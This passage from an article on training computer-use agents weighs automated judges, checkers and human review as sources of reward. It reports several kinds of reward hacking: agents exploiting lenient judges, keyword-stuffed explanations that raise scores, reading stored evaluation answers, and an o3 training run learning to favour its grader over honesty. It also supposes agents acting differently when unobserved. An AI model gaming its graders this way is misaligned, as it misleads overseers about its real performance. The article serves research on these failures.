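CUAJudge's pass rate was 7.4 points below the checkers' at the start of training and 17.7 points above it by the end, so judging by rewards alone, its agent would have seemed to be learning fastest. OS-Themis was hard to exploit, but the agent trained with it improved little.

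The checkers' own figure is zero by definition, so it does not show that agents cannot exploit them. An agent trained on a checker that reads only the list of orders could learn to buy the cereal and ignore an unwanted subscription. Some of SeekJudge's unconfirmed 4.2 points may also come from good work that the checkers wrongly rejected. People would have to review those runs to find out.

Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern on live websites, where no checker was available. They trained a small agent, OpenWebRL-4B, with rewards from GPT-4.1, which raised its average success on three benchmarks from 52.0% to 68.4%. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1's verdicts, and an agent trained with that judge reached 68.3%. When they instead used an ordinary model of the same size, Qwen3-VL-8B, as the judge, training rewards rose higher but the agent's test success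 was much lower.

Agents can exploit a judge without breaking any rules. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise the system's score from a judge. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program instructed the system to begin every explanation with a stock paragraph full of them. This raised the system's score without improving its work. In early tests without proper isolation, agents also found stored results from previous evaluations and read the answers.

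Training may even teach a model to care about the grader in general. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this on several stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had included no safety training. They made two copies of the model at each stage. One copy read invented documents in which its grader preferred one coding style and its developers or users preferred another. The other copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then measured

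grader gap = how often the model used a style when the grader wanted it − how often it used the same style when the grader did not

A model that ignored its grader would have a gap of zero or less. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while the gaps for conflicts between other authorities stayed small. In further tests, whether the version from late in training would keep a promise or refuse to falsify a report depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

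The study tested coding style and honesty, not computer use. But computer-use agents learn by similar methods, so one could plausibly learn to write closing messages that its judge rates highly. It might then behave differently when its context suggested that nobody was grading it.

### Why people seldom supply the reward

The *OpenWebRL* experiments show why developers automate the reward. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545 with GPT-4.1. If a person took ten minutes per verdict and earned $10 an hour, the same number would take 7,200 hours and cost $72,000.

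Delay is as serious a problem as cost. Spread evenly over 90 rounds of training, the work comes to 480 verdicts per round, which would take twenty reviewers four hours while the agent waited for its rewards. Wan and colleagues thought even SeekJudge's 18-second overhead per round of interaction was worth reducing, and they cut it to about 8 seconds by running Condense and Ground while the computer was still carrying out the agent's actions.

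*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study outside computer use, describes dense human feedback throughout this kind of training as infeasible. People can still influence the reward indirectly, for example by making comparisons that a reward model learns from. Recent reports on computer-use agents describe several other ways people contribute.

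**Demonstrations.** Wang and colleagues trained OpenCUA's agents on recordings of people using computers, and reviewers checked every task. *UI-Mate* started mainly with runs by AI agents, but these were skewed towards tasks that agents could already do, so it added recordings of people's real work to cover less common situations.

Human labels can help developers set the criteria for judging agents, as did the 20 labelled trajectories behind SeekJudge and the labels that guided the design of the Universal Verifier. But too few labels can mislead a developer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the researchers tuned a judge on 15 cases until it agreed with people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, it agreed only 51.9% of the time.

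**Calibration.** A developer can use labelled runs to estimate a judge's error rates and adjust the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use the formula

corrected reward = (verdict − p) ÷ (1 − p − q)

where p is the false positive rate, q is the false negative rate, and the verdict is 1 or 0. If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes about −0.17. Real successes then receive an average reward of 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, which is 1, and real failures receive an average of 0.

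In Sumyk and Kosovan's experiments, agents trained on the corrected reward succeeded 5.1 percentage points more often than agents trained on the raw verdicts, averaged over three desktop benchmarks. The size of this gain is puzzling, because the formula only stretches and shifts the reward. Runs the judge passed still score higher than runs it failed, and its individual mistakes remain. They acknowledge that such a change should not matter on average in this kind of training, though it can affect how stable the training is. With GRPO, the correction would cancel out if the same error rates applied to the whole group. Calibration may therefore be more useful for estimating how often an agent succeeds than for improving what it learns.

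**Audits.** People can also review a sample of runs during training. The most informative sample would come from the runs that the judge scores highest, since training reinforces behaviour that the judge overrates. The sample could be small. If a quarter of the top-scoring runs were failures, a random sample of 20 would include at least one failure 99.7% of the time and take about three hours to review. Reviewers would still have to recognise the failure, which may require access to files or accounts as well as the recording.

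Published checks are often less targeted. In the study of rubric-based training, two of the researchers scored 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps to check their reference judge. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close agreement, but a random sample this small could easily miss a trick that appears in only a few runs.

*UI-Mate* tests its checkers before using them for rewards, much as the Veritas researchers did. Each checker must reject a plausible but wrong result and accept an unusual but valid one. Real runs then reveal problems that the tests missed, and the developers repair the task or its checker. Much of this work is automatic, so it replaces some human auditing, but test cases written by an AI system may not cover every trick that an agent will discover.

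### Can automatic signals replace people?

The case for replacing human judgement in training depends on three premises:

1. A judge agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.
2. It still does so after an agent has trained on its verdicts.
3. Human verdicts are the right standard for the judge to match.

There is fairly good evidence that judges agree with people on ordinary runs. The best judges match the human labels about as often as two people match each other, though that comparison makes the judges look better than they are. A judge can also be better than a checker. Wan and colleagues ran a judge based on OpenAI's Codex on about 1,000 runs, and it disagreed with the checkers on 71. A person who did not know which verdict came from the judge agreed with it in 48 of those cases.

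On CUAStepBench, however, which deliberately includes hard cases, an independent expert who reviewed each run once had an F1 of 82.2, compared with 77.9 for the Codex judge and 74.2 for SeekJudge. In the *OSReward* study, Sun and colleagues found that repeating the same judgement with some randomness changed 6% to 9% of verdicts. Such changes may largely cancel out in a benchmark score, but in training each wrong verdict can reward the wrong run. Judges have also done badly on rare side effects and impossible subgoals, which average agreement barely reflects.

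**Agreement after training.** Some judges stay useful throughout a training run. The agents trained with SeekJudge and with *OpenWebRL*'s small judge both improved on separate tests. But the CUAJudge and Qwen3-VL-8B results show that other judges do not stay useful, and a judge's score on finished runs may be a poor predictor of which ones will. On one benchmark of finished runs, CUAJudge had an F1 of 83.8 and SeekJudge 85.1. If the version of CUAJudge used for training performed about as well, that difference was too small to predict how much better SeekJudge would work in training.

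Sumyk and Kosovan also warn that a judge's error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches new screens. One response is to keep training the judge on the agent's latest runs, as a system called WebRL does according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*. This helps only if the new labels are right. If they come from another model that makes the same mistakes, the agent can keep exploiting them. The survey describes keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open challenge. The evidence so far therefore supports trusting a particular judge in a training run that someone has checked, but not assuming that the judge will keep agreeing with people.

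Human judgement is an obvious standard for agents because they are supposed to do what users want, but annotators are usually not the users, and they follow written rules that users may not share. *OSReward* counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had neither looked it up nor verified it. This rule is sensible for training because it discourages guessing, but a user who only wanted the answer might have been satisfied with a correct guess.

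Annotators also miss things, and a model judge that imitated them perfectly would miss the same things. An agent can learn to exploit a human reviewer's habits, just as it can exploit a model judge's. For example, it might write a persuasive summary for a reviewer who is too busy to open the screenshots.

Annotators can be wrong, but that does not make it easier to justify replacing them with an automatic judge. When the two disagree, the judge might be right, but agreement rates cannot show this, so someone has to check both verdicts against better evidence. In the cereal case, the shop's records would show whether the agent placed an order, but only the shopper could say whether they wanted it to pay without asking first.
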